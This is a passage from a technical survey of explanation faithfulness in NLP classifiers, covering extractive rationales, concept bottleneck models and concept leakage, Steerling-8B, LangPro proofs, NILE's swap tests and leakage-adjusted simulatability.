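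On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the sentences selected by Yeo and colleagues' method had an F1 overlap of 80.1% with those people highlighted, compared with 83.4% when the selector learned from all the human highlights and 38.9% for a method that used none. Label accuracy was 93.7%, slightly above the 93% of a classifier that read the full document. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the overlap was only 29.6%. Human rationales there can run to six consecutive sentences, some of which seem irrelevant by themselves, and the selector chose only a fifth as many sentences as people did.

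All these overlap scores measure plausibility. Yeo and colleagues did not test faithfulness because they assumed that the design made the model faithful, and the "Iran" example shows why that assumption is risky. Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by separating explanations from evidence. In one film-review dataset, "horror" predicts a negative label because horror films get worse ratings. If the classifier used the word, it belongs in an explanation of the classifier but not in the evidence that the review is negative, because it doesn't show that the reviewer disliked the film.

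If the aim is to show evidence for a label, the model can choose the label first. Pruthi and colleagues' model labels the full review, then extracts words that support that label. Although it had highlights for fewer than 5% of the reviews, it was as accurate as an ordinary classifier, at 93.2%. Its F1 overlap with human highlights was 46.3%, compared with 27.7% for words chosen by attention alone. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly propose that a model predict from the full text, select a passage, then check that the passage alone produces the same label. A private code between the selector and the classifier then serves no purpose, because the selector can no longer influence the label. But this approach also gives up the guarantee that the classifier read only the passage shown. The classifier has used the whole text, and the passage is only part of what might have affected the label.

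Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, kept joint training but added comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with human highlights to the training objective. Their best version improved a combined score for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility over earlier methods by 11% on e-SNLI and 3% on CoS-E. In their equations, however, the classifier also predicts from the full text. Once a model has been trained on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, high scores on them are weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful in any wider sense.

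### When the reason is not in the text

Extractive rationales suit tasks where the text states the evidence outright. To check the claim that *Kung Fu Panda* made more than $1 million on its opening day, a reader needs only the sentence that gives that day's earnings as $20.3 million. Extractive rationales suit NLI less well, because the difficulty usually lies in how the two texts relate. The texts are also short (pairs in e-SNLI average 16 words), so there is little irrelevant text to remove.

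With the truck pair, a selector might pass only "leans over" and "touching" to the classifier, which might then return entailment. The user would know that the classifier's final step didn't use the orange vest, but no selection can include the unstated assumption that links the two phrases. The explanation would be the same if the classifier had only learned that "touching" often goes with entailment. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH shows which words the classifier used but not how it used them.

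Human highlights can make this problem worse for NLI. The e-SNLI rules barred workers from highlighting the premise in neutral pairs and required them to highlight it in all others. A selector that imitates the workers perfectly will therefore select nothing from the premise when, and only when, the label is neutral. The classifier could learn to recognise every neutral pair from the empty premise, whatever words were selected. This signal comes from the annotation rules, so it exists before training begins, and it is separate from leakage through the wording of free-text explanations.

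## The case for named factors and a simple final step

FRESH guarantees that its final classifier receives only the selected words, but that classifier is still a large network, so users can't follow how it gets from those words to the label. Other designs make the last step simple enough to check by hand. A network first turns the text into scores for a few named factors, such as the food and the service in a restaurant review. The last step multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the label.

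This design could remove the main obstacle to applying Rudin's argument to text, which is that her models rely on meaningful data columns and a sentence has none. A network builds the columns, and a model about as simple as her three if-then rules uses them to classify the text.

Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One function, φ, maps the input x to a list of scores c, and a second function, ψ, maps the scores to the label y:

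c = φ(x)

y = ψ(c)

Researchers usually call the factors concepts. The layer that holds their scores is a bottleneck because the text can affect the label only through it. A concept bottleneck is therefore an explain-then-predict model whose explanation is a list of named numbers. In the original version ψ is linear, so it computes a total

s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where the weights w and the starting value b are the same for every text. With two labels, the model returns "positive" if s is above zero and "negative" otherwise.

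### Correcting one score

An invented review reads, "The soup was good and cheap, but it took an hour to arrive. Brilliant service." A network scores it on food, service and value, from −1 for terrible to 1 for excellent. The starting value b is zero.

| Factor | Score | Weight | Contribution | Corrected score | Corrected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
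| Service | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Value | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.0 | | −0.8 |

The network failed to detect the sarcasm, so the classifier labels the review positive. A reader can see the mistake in the first two columns. Changing the service score from 0.8 to −0.8 lowers the total from 4.0 to −0.8 and makes the label negative. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

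A user of the 2018 e-SNLI pipeline could also rewrite the explanation and run the second network again, but couldn't predict the result. Here the user can calculate it. Food and value contribute 1.6 between them and service has a weight of 3, so the label turns negative once the service score drops below about −0.53. The weights also apply to every review, so the restaurant's owner can see that the model always counts service three times as heavily as value. LIME's weights look similar, but they approximate a black box near one text, while these weights make up the entire last step.

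The correction fixes one label without teaching the network to recognise sarcasm, and somebody has to notice the wrong score first. It also can't supply a factor that the designer left out. The model has no score for hygiene, so if a customer reports a hair in the soup, it must either leave out the complaint or record it under a factor that doesn't fit.

### Where the factors come from

The original design needs training examples that have a correct score for every factor as well as a label. Paying people to provide the scores is expensive, and somebody has to think of the factors first. For text, designers now often use language models for both tasks, though the resulting scores may not be correct.

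A language model might propose factors for describing a film, such as "acting", "thrilling" and "emotional". It can then score each text on each factor, so nobody has to annotate the factors by hand. A small final layer learns to predict the label from the scores. Ludan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to propose and score the factors in their Text Bottleneck Models.

Concept Bottleneck LLMs, which Chung-En Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, get their scores differently. ChatGPT proposes the factors for each task. An embedding model then turns each factor and each training text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A text's score for a factor is how close their two lists are, and the concept layer learns to reproduce these scores. The team prepared factors for film reviews, business reviews and news stories. The news factors covered the world, sport, business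 and technology.

Factors like these suit reviews, where people broadly agree on what matters. Hate speech is harder because it depends heavily on tone and context. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) therefore used adjectives as their factors. They drew the initial list from descriptions in earlier research and refined it with social scientists. A language model rates how well each adjective fits a post. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, the team computed the ratings as probabilities, in a way that gives the same result every time.

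The task was to recognise hate speech and counter speech, which is replies that oppose hate speech, for example with facts or appeals to empathy. On five datasets from platforms such as Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, the model averaged a macro-F1 of 0.69. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The model beat the most recent published results on four of the five datasets. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added a transformer's representation of the text to the adjectives, performance rose by 1.8% on average, so the adjectives had evidently left out a little useful information. In the combined model, however, the text can also affect the label without passing through any adjective.

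Their final step is a weighted sum with a learned gate that controls how much each adjective counts, so the weighting is not entirely fixed. Training also penalises the use of many adjectives at once. As a result, a moderator gets a shorter explanation, but has to understand both the gate and the sum to check it.

### Naming the factors afterwards

A designer can also name the factors after the network has learned them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches small modules to several layers of a pretrained network. Each module reduces the network's numbers for every word to a few factor scores. Learned gates filter these scores, and the module combines them into one summary of the whole text. The classifier receives only the summaries.

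Training uses the correct labels but no annotations of the factors. Extra penalties discourage the factors from duplicating one another. After training, the researchers collect the phrases and example texts that go with each factor, and a language model uses them to propose a name. Ranjbar and colleagues treat these names as descriptions of the evidence and don't assume that every factor has a clean meaning.

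The loss in accuracy depended on the task. On a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the model scored close to ModernBERT, an unconstrained network. On GoEmotions, which has many overlapping emotion labels, its macro-F1 was lower than that of the unconstrained RoBERTa, especially for rare emotions. Starting from a network already trained on the task, and freezing it, closed much of this gap. On the news topics of AG News, the model was competitive with Concept Bottleneck LLMs. On a harder test, filling in a missing verb from a full vocabulary, a matched model without concepts ranked the candidates better. A few factors may be enough to recognise an insult but not to choose among thousands of words.

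To check that the classifier relied on the factors, Ranjbar and colleagues deleted the ones that most supported each prediction. This had a much larger effect than deleting the same number at random. The result confirms that the classifier uses those factors, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because the researchers picked them for their influence on the prediction. A factor with a completely wrong name would do just as well on this test. The researchers accept that the test doesn't show each factor to be a clean concept, and they examine the names separately.

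### What a weighted sum costs

The clearest measurements of the loss in accuracy come from images. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs on photographs of birds and other animals in which people had annotated factors such as the colour of a bird's bill.

| Classification accuracy (%) | Birds | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 82.5 | 95.3 |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 75.2 | 92.3 |
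| "Hard" bottleneck, with yes-or-no factors | 70.8 | 90.1 |
| Chat-CBM | 81.5 | 96.4 |

The standard bottleneck lost 7.3 points on birds even though it got 96.5% of the factors right. Each bird in this dataset has 112 factors, so an average of about four are wrong per photograph, and telling similar species apart can depend on just one or two details.

He and colleagues blame the weighted sum for part of the problem. It treats each factor as a number and ignores what the factor's name means. Users can also only edit the scores that already exist. Chat-CBM replaces the sum with a 70-billion-parameter language model, which receives the names of the factors found in the photograph, some worked examples and a shortlist of species from the ordinary bottleneck.

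In one example, the system wrongly recorded a crested auklet's eyes and bill as black and identified the bird as a rhinoceros auklet. A user could correct it by writing that the eyes were white and the bill orange-red, or by mentioning a forward-arching feather on the head, which wasn't among the system's factors. Either message led to the right answer. The restaurant's owner would need to be able to send a message like this to report the hair in the soup.

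Chat-CBM recovered most of the lost accuracy on birds and did slightly better than the black box on other animals, though it brought no improvement on a third dataset. But its language model is too large to check by hand. The model can draw on anything it has learned about auklets, and its written reasons raise the same doubts as those of any self-rationalising model. Chat-CBM keeps the readable factors but gives up the readable calculation, which was the main reason to prefer a concept bottleneck to a pipeline that passes a sentence between two networks.

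Some models described in terms of "concepts" have no bottleneck. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) treats phrases as concepts. Its model scores each phrase in the input for its contribution to the label and retrieves related phrases from the training data. For a review that praises a restaurant's soup, it might show "the good soup" from the review itself and "excellent taste" from the training data.

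Adding these layers to RoBERTa didn't reduce accuracy, which went from 94.8% to 95.1% on film-review sentences and from 97.0% to 97.6% on questions sorted into six types. But the model computes its label from a representation of the whole text, then compares each phrase with that representation. Although the comparisons influence the network during training, because it also learns to predict the label from the phrases, they don't affect the label it gives a new review. These results are therefore no evidence that a bottleneck preserves accuracy.

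Rajagopal and colleagues also found that the retrieved phrases alone predicted sentiment better than the full text. They suggest that these phrases help disambiguate the text. Alternatively, the model may be retrieving phrases using a representation already trained to predict the label. Retrieving "excellent taste" may then only reflect a prediction of "positive", whatever the customer wrote.

### Concept leakage

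A real bottleneck can have a similar problem, called concept leakage, in which a factor's score carries information about something other than the factor it is named for. Suppose a review says only "The lamb was raw." The correct score for service is 0. But if the network learned its scores and the final weights together, mainly to predict labels accurately, it may have learned to lower the service score whenever a review seems negative overall. If it gives service a score of −0.4, which contributes −1.2 to the total, the owner will wrongly conclude that the customer complained about the waiters.

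The calculation is still correct. Changing the service score would alter the label exactly as the weights predict, so an intervention wouldn't expose the fault. Madsen and colleagues, who trained Steerling-8B, use this distinction to define two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a factor. It is semantically faithful if the factor's name also describes what the score contains. Their example is a factor called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Someone could measure its effect on the output perfectly without knowing that gender was involved.

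Decimal scores leave a lot of room for leakage. The difference between 0.71 and 0.74 may mean nothing to a reader but still affect the final layer's prediction. Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of that room, and in the comparison by He and colleagues it reduced accuracy on birds from 75.2% to 70.8%. Part of the drop could come from reduced leakage, but rounding also discards legitimate information, such as the network's confidence that a bill is orange.

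As another defence, Koh and colleagues trained the two steps separately. The first network learns only to match the annotated factors, and the final layer learns from those annotations instead of the network's scores. Training the final layer therefore doesn't push the network to encode extra information in its scores. The final layer may do worse when it later receives the network's imperfect scores, for much the same reason that the e-SNLI label network did worse on generated explanations than on human ones.

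Separate training doesn't remove every source of leakage. A language model that has never been trained on the labels might still score service lower because the reviewer is angry overall, as a person filling in a questionnaire might.

### The residual channel

A short list of factors can't hold everything useful in a text, so some designers add another term to the sum:

s = b + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ + r(x)

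The residual r(x) is computed directly from the text and is not a named factor. It recovers accuracy by letting the model use information that the factors missed, but it also lets the text affect the label without going through the factors.

If the residual in the restaurant example is 1.5, the original total becomes 5.5. After someone corrects the service score, the total is 0.7 instead of the −0.8 it would be without the residual, so the label stays positive. The owner can see that something outside the three factors outweighed the correction, but not what it was. The owner can at least see the size of the residual, which isn't visible in a model that receives both the text and a written explanation.

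### Steerling-8B

The largest test of named factors so far is Steerling-8B, a text generator rather than a classifier. At each position it scores every word in its vocabulary, and its concept layer is meant to explain these scores. If someone prompted it to judge a review, the layer could explain the score of the word "positive".

The team first needed a list of factors broad enough for general text. Language models tagged 44 million passages, and the team grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts. Nearly all of these are topics, and the rest are about 80 tones, 38 demographic references and a few categories related to alignment. A smaller network then labeled the training data, about 11 billion passages, with these concepts.

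These annotations state that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, not at which word. During training, Steerling-8B combines its scores for the separate positions into one for the passage:

passage score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₘ)

where k₁ to kₘ are the concept's scores at the positions the model has to fill in. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a passage score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One high score anywhere is enough to satisfy the annotation, so this training gives only loose guidance about which word expresses the concept.

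A transformer normally passes a list of numbers, h, to its output layer. Steerling-8B splits this list into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts, each weighted by its score. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 more concepts that the model learned without predefined names. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. Late in training, the team limited the model to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

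The split is exact because the residual is defined as ε = h − k − u, so the three parts always add up to the numbers that the transformer would have passed on anyway. If the concept layer mistakes a passage about football for one about cookery, k changes, ε changes by the opposite amount, and the output stays the same. Correcting the mistake changes the output only if the residual is held fixed rather than recalculated. The sum is therefore a true breakdown of each word's score, but it doesn't force the model to reach that score through the named concepts.

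Madsen and colleagues try to train the model to rely on the concepts. They randomly suppress the residual, train the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones leave out, and penalise overlap between the two groups. To limit leakage, they first replace the model's own concepts with the annotated ones, then gradually phase out the replacement. They also tried removing the residual entirely, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it.

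They measure success by the share of a word's score that comes from concepts:

concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)

K, U and R are the contributions of named concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual, and the bars mean that the sign is ignored. This share was 0.85 after the first stage of training and 0.89 after the last, so the residual is fairly small. But the formula counts named and unnamed concepts equally, so a high share doesn't mean that a reader could recognise most of what determined the word. For example, invented contributions of 1 from named concepts, 8.5 from unnamed ones and 1.2 from the residual would also give a share of 0.89.

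The penalty for overlap also worked less well by the end. Measured dependence between named and unnamed concepts fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during the second stage of training, then rose to 2.86 during training to follow instructions. The more the two groups overlap, the less meaningful it is to attribute an effect to one of them.

Intervention has had mixed results. To steer the model towards a concept, researchers added that concept's numbers to the network before the concept layer. A language model then scored the generated text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read.

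| | Concept expressed | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first stage, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After first stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After first stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text read much worse. After the first stage, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered. Training had not included such changes, so the team added some in the second stage. Steering then improved, but its combined score only matched the earlier score for ordinary prompting.

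The claim that Steerling-8B stays within about 10% of its peers refers to its average score on seven benchmarks before instruction training. The model compares less favourably on six benchmarks after that training.

| Average benchmark score (%) | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
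| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, the six peers average 57.8%, and Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower in relative terms. After instruction training, the five peers with scores average 45.4%, and the relative gap is 26%. The peers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which could explain much of the difference. They also differ in their data and training methods, so we can't tell from the table how much the concept layer itself lowers the scores. All of the figures for Steerling-8B come from its developer, and most of the peers' scores come from other teams' reports. The results show that a model with tens of thousands of named concepts can be reasonably capable, but they are much weaker evidence that the named concepts explain its behavior.

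### Letting a prover decide

Named factors help most when a label depends on several separate qualities, as a restaurant review's rating does. They suit NLI less well. For the pair in which a man leans over a pickup truck, "vehicles" and "clothing" would be accurate factors, but they wouldn't help to decide whether he is touching the truck. A factor such as "the premise implies physical contact" would answer that question, but it is nearly the label itself, and the final sum would be simple only because an opaque network had already made the difficult judgment.

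Logical proofs are the strictest way to show how that judgment is made. A program translates both sentences into logic, and a prover derives the label by applying explicit rules. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023) describes one such system, LangPro, which looks for counterexamples. To prove that two sentences contradict each other, it assumes that both are true and tries to construct a situation in which they could be. If every attempt ends in an inconsistency, LangPro has proved the contradiction.

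One of his examples has the premise "Many birds hover high" and the hypothesis "Few birds fly". LangPro proceeds as follows:

1. It assumes that both sentences are true.
2. It applies a rule about "many" and "few" that leaves two possibilities to explore.
3. In the first, something hovers high but doesn't fly. This is impossible, because hovering is a kind of flying.
4. In the second, "many" and "few" would have to be true of the same things, which is also impossible.
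5. No possibility remains, so LangPro returns contradiction.

A reader can check each step and see which facts the label depends on. If hovering didn't imply flying, the first possibility would stay open and the proof would fail. Unlike a list of important words, the proof also shows the direction of the implication. It requires that whatever hovers also flies, but not that whatever flies also hovers.

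LangPro correctly labels 84% of the pairs in SICK, a dataset of fairly simple sentence pairs. Abzianidze describes this as human-level performance. When LangPro finds a proof, its label is correct 94% of the time (its precision), and he attributes many of the apparent errors to mislabeled pairs in SICK. Another prover with similar accuracy has a precision of 84%.

LangPro's weak point is its coverage. Abzianidze conservatively estimates that it could supply proofs for at least 20,000 of the more than one million human-annotated NLI problems, or about 2%. He acknowledges that neural networks achieve the best results on the main NLI datasets.

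The truck pair shows why coverage is hard to extend. A prover could return entailment only if somebody had given it the unstated assumption that people who lean over a truck touch it. Without that assumption, the prover can prove neither entailment nor contradiction and can at best return neutral, which is wrong according to the pair's SNLI label. Everyday inference relies on a vast number of such assumptions, many of which are only usually true.

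Neutral labels are also harder to explain, because there is no proof of neutrality comparable to a proof of entailment. When the prover finds no proof, the hypothesis may be independent of the premise, or the prover may lack a fact it needed. The translation into logic can also be wrong, in which case a valid proof is about a different sentence from the original.

Abzianidze proposes using LangPro's proofs to test neural networks, which would have to produce the proof, or a simplified sketch of it, along with the label. A network might choose the label first and construct the proof to fit, just as a self-rationalising model can write a reason for a label it has already chosen. This matters less with a complete formal proof, because a simple program can check every step and reject the label if any step fails. The proof might still misdescribe how the network reached the label, but the label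 would have to follow from the proof.

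## Does the label depend on what the explanation says?

A program can't check a written explanation the way it can check a formal proof. The label in the 2018 e-SNLI pipeline depended on the explanation, but it may not have depended on the reason the explanation gave.

Sawan Kumar and Partha Talukdar made this objection in 2020, in the paper that introduced *NILE*. They argued that a network must infer the right label before it can write the reason for it. The first network then writes the type of sentence that people use for that label, and the second network only has to recognise the type. If so, the pipeline works much like a classifier that picks a label and then justifies it.

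### Form and content

The explanations in e-SNLI follow recognisable patterns. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, listed the templates that fit most of them. These are a few:

| Label | Typical templates |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "X implies Y", "X is a type of Y" |
| Neutral | "Just because X doesn't mean Y", "Not all X are Y" |
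| Contradiction | "X is not Y", "One cannot X and Y at the same time" |

Nobody told the annotators to write this way, but a network trained on their sentences learns the same patterns. When the attention version of the 2018 pipeline explained the SNLI test pairs, 97.4% of its explanations matched a template, contained a "not", or both.

The sentence "Just because a man leans over a truck doesn't mean he is touching it" has the form "Just because ... doesn't mean ...", and its content is whatever fills the gaps. A label network that had learned only to associate this form with the neutral label would also return neutral for "Just because a dog is wet doesn't mean it is Tuesday."

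We can measure the part that content plays in the same way as the direct and indirect effects of a text. Write a for the form of an explanation, c for its content and Y(a, c) for the outcome. Then:

content effect = E[ Y(a₀, c₀) − Y(a₀, c₁) ]

where c₁ comes from a different explanation with the same form. If this effect is zero, the explanation still mediates between the text and the label, but only through its form. A user who corrected a false reason without changing the type of sentence would get the same label back. A sensible reason would also be no better evidence for the label than nonsense.

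The label network's 96.83% accuracy on human explanations doesn't settle the question, because either form or content could produce it.

The first network infers the label before it writes, which isn't a serious problem in itself. A doctor may suspect a diagnosis before writing down the reasons for it, and a colleague who reads only those reasons can still reject it. The problem arises if the colleague reads only the conclusion.

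### How NILE works

Kumar and Talukdar designed *NILE* so that the form of an explanation could not reveal the label. They fine-tuned three copies of the language model GPT-2 to generate explanations, one for each label. Each copy was trained only on human explanations for its own label, and it generates an explanation for every sentence pair, even when that label is wrong.

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a child reaching up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is "A child is playing with a ball." The entailment generator wrote "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction generator wrote "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball." The neutral generator wrote that reaching for the propeller doesn't mean the child is playing with a ball. The correct label is contradiction, though the neutral explanation is also reasonable.

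A second network, the explanation processor, then chooses among the three. In the simplest version, called Independent, it gives each explanation a score

score(label) = W · F(premise, hypothesis, explanation for that label)

and returns the label with the highest score. F is a pretrained network, RoBERTa, and W is a set of learned weights. Both are the same for all three labels. If the processor ignored the explanations, it would therefore give all three labels the same score and could do no better than guess.

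A version called Aggregate also counts a bad explanation for one label as evidence for another. If the entailment generator's best explanation is "A dog is a cat", that supports contradiction. A third version, Append, joins all three explanations into one string, but its design doesn't force the label to depend on them.

Kumar and Talukdar noticed that even the Independent version has a loophole. The processor receives the premise and hypothesis as well as an explanation. It could use the words "is a type of" to identify an entailment explanation, then predict from the two sentences alone whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The explanation would determine which label the processor tests for, but not the result of the test.

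To keep the processor from relying on an explanation's form, they trained it on negative examples. For an entailment pair, they sampled entailment explanations written for other pairs and trained the processor to score the pair's own explanation higher. All these explanations have the same form, so the processor can distinguish them only by their content.

The added constraints reduced accuracy only slightly. With negative examples, NILE labelled 90.7% of the SNLI test set correctly in the Independent version and 90.9% in the Aggregate version. The post-hoc baseline, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier that chose a label from the two sentences and then displayed the matching generator's explanation, scored 91.5%. Five annotators also graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. On average, they accepted 82.4 from the Independent version and 81.4 from each of the other two systems, so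 someone who read only the output could not have told which systems used their explanations to choose the label.

### Swapping in the wrong reason

Kumar and Talukdar ran three tests of whether the processor depended on the explanations. They erased the explanations, they erased the premise and hypothesis, and they replaced each explanation with a random one of the same type from another pair. The table gives label accuracy on the SNLI validation set.

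| Version | Normal input (%) | Explanations erased (%) | Sentences erased (%) | Explanations swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no negative examples | 91.6 | 33.8 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Aggregate, no negative examples | 91.6 | 33.8 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| Append, no negative examples | 91.7 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| Independent, negative examples | 91.3 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| Aggregate, negative examples | 91.2 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 31.6 |

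The last column shows accuracy when the explanations were about other sentences. Without negative examples, the Independent version was still right 88.1% of the time, so the content of its explanations contributed only 3.5 points. With negative examples, using explanations of other sentences lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to the level of guessing.

The erasure tests alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. Erasing the explanations reduced the Independent and Aggregate versions to guessing, with or without negative examples, which seems to show that the explanations were essential. The versions without negative examples could get many labels right from the form of an explanation, so they did much better when only the explanations remained. This made them look more faithful by the usual sufficiency test.

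*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a test of an explanation must be capable of refuting it. Erasing the explanations from the Independent version fails this condition, because the design gives all three labels the same score once the explanations are gone. Accuracy had to collapse no matter how little their content mattered.

The swap test could not have settled the dispute about the 2018 pipeline. The pipeline's label network never receives the premise and hypothesis, so its output can't depend on whether the explanation belongs to that pair. If the test replaces a neutral pair's explanation with one from another neutral pair, the network should still output neutral. Testing whether the network uses an explanation's content would require explanations whose form suggests one label and whose content supports another.

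NILE could pass the swap test without using the reason an explanation states, because the random explanations were mostly about other subjects. A processor could reject them by checking for shared words, then judge the pair from the premise and hypothesis as before. The next table shows how three imaginary processors would respond to explanations offered in support of entailment for the truck pair.

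| Explanation offered | Checks only the form | Checks the form and the subject | Checks the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning over a truck implies touching it | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A poodle is a type of dog | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Touching a truck implies leaning over it | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Nobody can lean over a truck without touching it | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

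The swap test uses explanations like the one about the poodle, which can't distinguish a processor that checks the subject from one that checks the reason, though explanations like the last two could. Training on random negative examples has the same weakness, because the processor can reject most of them by checking only the subject. Kumar and Talukdar accept that the processor could still learn other biases after their fix. They see NILE's main advantage as making such biases easy to test for and then repair.

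Another of Kumar and Talukdar's results is better evidence that an explanation's content can determine the label. They built a variant whose processor receives the three explanations but not the premise and hypothesis. Every pair comes with one explanation of each type, so the processor can't infer the right label from the types. This variant still labelled between 84.1% and 88.1% of the test set correctly. For comparison, the 2018 pipeline scored 86.2% when they rebuilt it with the same pretrained networks.

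The processor may have reached these scores by using the reasons in the explanations, for example by detecting that "A propeller is a type of ball" is false. But the explanations also repeat much of the original text. The neutral explanation in the propeller example mentions both the child reaching for the propeller and the child playing with a ball. A processor could reconstruct the sentence pair from that explanation and classify the pair directly, without using the reason.

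### One model, two contradictory reasons

If a model's explanations state what it relies on, it should not explain one label by a claim and another label by the opposite claim. Camburu and colleagues searched for such contradictions in the attention version of the 2018 pipeline. One search began with the premise that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair:

1. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model returned entailment and explained that "Snowboarding is done outside."
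2. The researchers' program produced statements that contradict this explanation, by deleting "not" where it occurred or by moving the content into another label's template. One of them was "Snowboarding is not done outside."
3. A separate network, trained to reconstruct a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, turned that statement into a new hypothesis, "The guy is outside."
4. The original model received the same premise with the new hypothesis. It returned contradiction and explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside."

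Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers judged 82% of the new hypotheses in a sample of 100 to be realistic, which leaves about 443 contradictions, or a success rate of 4.5%. The true number is probably higher, because the program counted a contradiction only if the model's new explanation matched one of the prepared statements word for word.

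Contradictions seem to be rare on ordinary inputs. The researchers read the model's explanations for the first 50 test pairs, 20 pairs about women and 16 about snowboarding, and found no contradictions. The model also did well when they swapped the words "bird" and "swan" between a premise and its hypothesis. It explained one version with "Not all birds are a swan" and the other with "A swan is a bird", so it got the direction of the implication right.

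Kumar and Talukdar cite the contradictions as support for their argument. A network that inferred a label, chose a matching template and filled in the gaps would produce this kind of reversal. But Camburu and colleagues note that a contradiction doesn't prove either explanation unfaithful. The model may have treated snowboarding as an outdoor activity in one case and an indoor one in the other. Its explanations would then be faithful, but its decision process would be flawed. Either way, a user who reads "Snowboarding is done outside" can't assume the model will apply this claim to the next pair.

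*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked for the reverse problem, in which the answer changes but the reasoning doesn't. It collected questions to which the same language model gave opposite answers under two conditions, then compared the written reasoning, leaving out the final part that attributes the answer to a source. The reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind identical answers. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o's reasoning became reliably less similar when its answer changed.

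This suggests that much of the reasoning was compatible with either answer. However, similarity measures can miss small but important differences, such as a "not" that turns a reason for an answer into a reason against it. Some models also rarely changed their answers. DeepSeek R1 did so on only three questions and a Llama model on six.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. An explanation can help just by revealing the label, so they scored explanations that reveal it separately from those that don't.

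Their observer, or simulator, is a T5 network. It predicts the model's label ŷ three times, from the text x and the explanation e together, from the text alone and from the explanation alone. Let 1[ŷ | x, e] equal 1 if the prediction from both is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and similarly for the other two. An explanation counts as leaking if 1[ŷ | e] = 1. Then:

LAS₁ = average of 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x] over leaking explanations

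LAS₀ = average of 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x] over non-leaking explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gives equal weight to explanations that reveal the label on their own and those that don't, regardless of how many are in each group. The groups are very unequal in e-SNLI, where the simulator could predict the label from about 97% of the human explanations alone. For CoS-E, the figure was about 85%.

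Suppose, with invented numbers, that 970 of 1,000 explanations leak. Among these, adding the explanation raises the number of correct simulator predictions from 900 to 968, a gain of 7 points. Among the other 30, it lowers the number from 21 to 18, a loss of 10 points. The plain average over all 1,000 is a gain of 6.5 points, but LAS is −1.5. One more wrong prediction among the 30 would lower LAS by another 1.7 points, so the score can depend heavily on a few cases.

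Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four designs built on T5:

| Source of the explanation | LAS on e-SNLI | LAS on CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| One network, explanation generated from the text and the predicted label | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| One network, explanation generated from the text only | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| Two networks, one explanation passed on with the text | 0.6 | 3.8 |
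| Two networks, one explanation per label passed on with the text | 6.7 | 10.3 |

On both datasets, models that generated explanations for a particular label scored higher than the corresponding models that generated them without a label. The last design, which has the same structure as NILE, came close to or exceeded the human scores.

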